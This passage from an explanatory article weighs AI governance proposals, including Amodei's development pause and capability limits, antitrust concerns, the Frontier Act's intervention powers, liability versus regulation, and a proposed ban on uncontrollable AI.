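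A rival that ignored the wait would gain instead. In the same example, its capability would double every month while the leader's doubled every four months. This is why Amodei wants a law that binds every company, and why he pairs a slowdown with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up. Rules that balance power among American companies could still leave other countries further behind.

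A limit on capability would also let followers catch up, since the leader would have to stop at the limit until it could show that its safeguards were good enough. Companies at the limit would still differ in how many copies of their AI they could run, so those with the most compute would keep their advantage in AI labour. OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. But a company might stay within a limit on perplexity while making its model more capable in the later stages of training, because perplexity doesn't measure those gains.

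Sacks's remark about a cartel is partly justified, because an agreement between competitors on how good their products may become resembles the agreements that competition law exists to prevent. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that in September Amodei suggested governments provide only limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A narrow exemption could let companies share test results and agree on safeguards while forbidding them to discuss prices or divide up customers. Public authorities could also set the limits themselves, but that would give them more power.

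How much power officials gain depends on when they may intervene. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Amodei would let the government stop a model above certain thresholds if it lacked adequate safeguards, even without an imminent threat, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Officials could also extend the waiting period considerably. These powers would let them act before a danger became obvious, but would also give a president more chances to hold back a company that had displeased him. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

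Liability, which Sacks prefers, gives officials less discretion and does not impose the same fixed cost on every company. According to Constantin, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence. Amodei wants to add regulation to liability. A company worth $1.5 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so liability alone gives its owners too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Liability also does little about concentration, because a company can become dangerously powerful without selling anyone a defective product.

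Some critics of Amodei want to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would address the first premise by limiting how much AI could increase what anyone can do. It would prevent the most extreme advantages if everyone obeyed it, but a government or company that broke it in secret could end up with no serious rival.

So far, companies have tried only the voluntary parts of these plans. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators, though Mowshowitz says they lack the full access that employees have. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Congress has passed none of the proposed rules. AP expects Democrats to have a new opportunity, perhaps with help from some Republicans, when they take control of Congress in 2027. Trump, however, has encouraged the industry to police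 itself.
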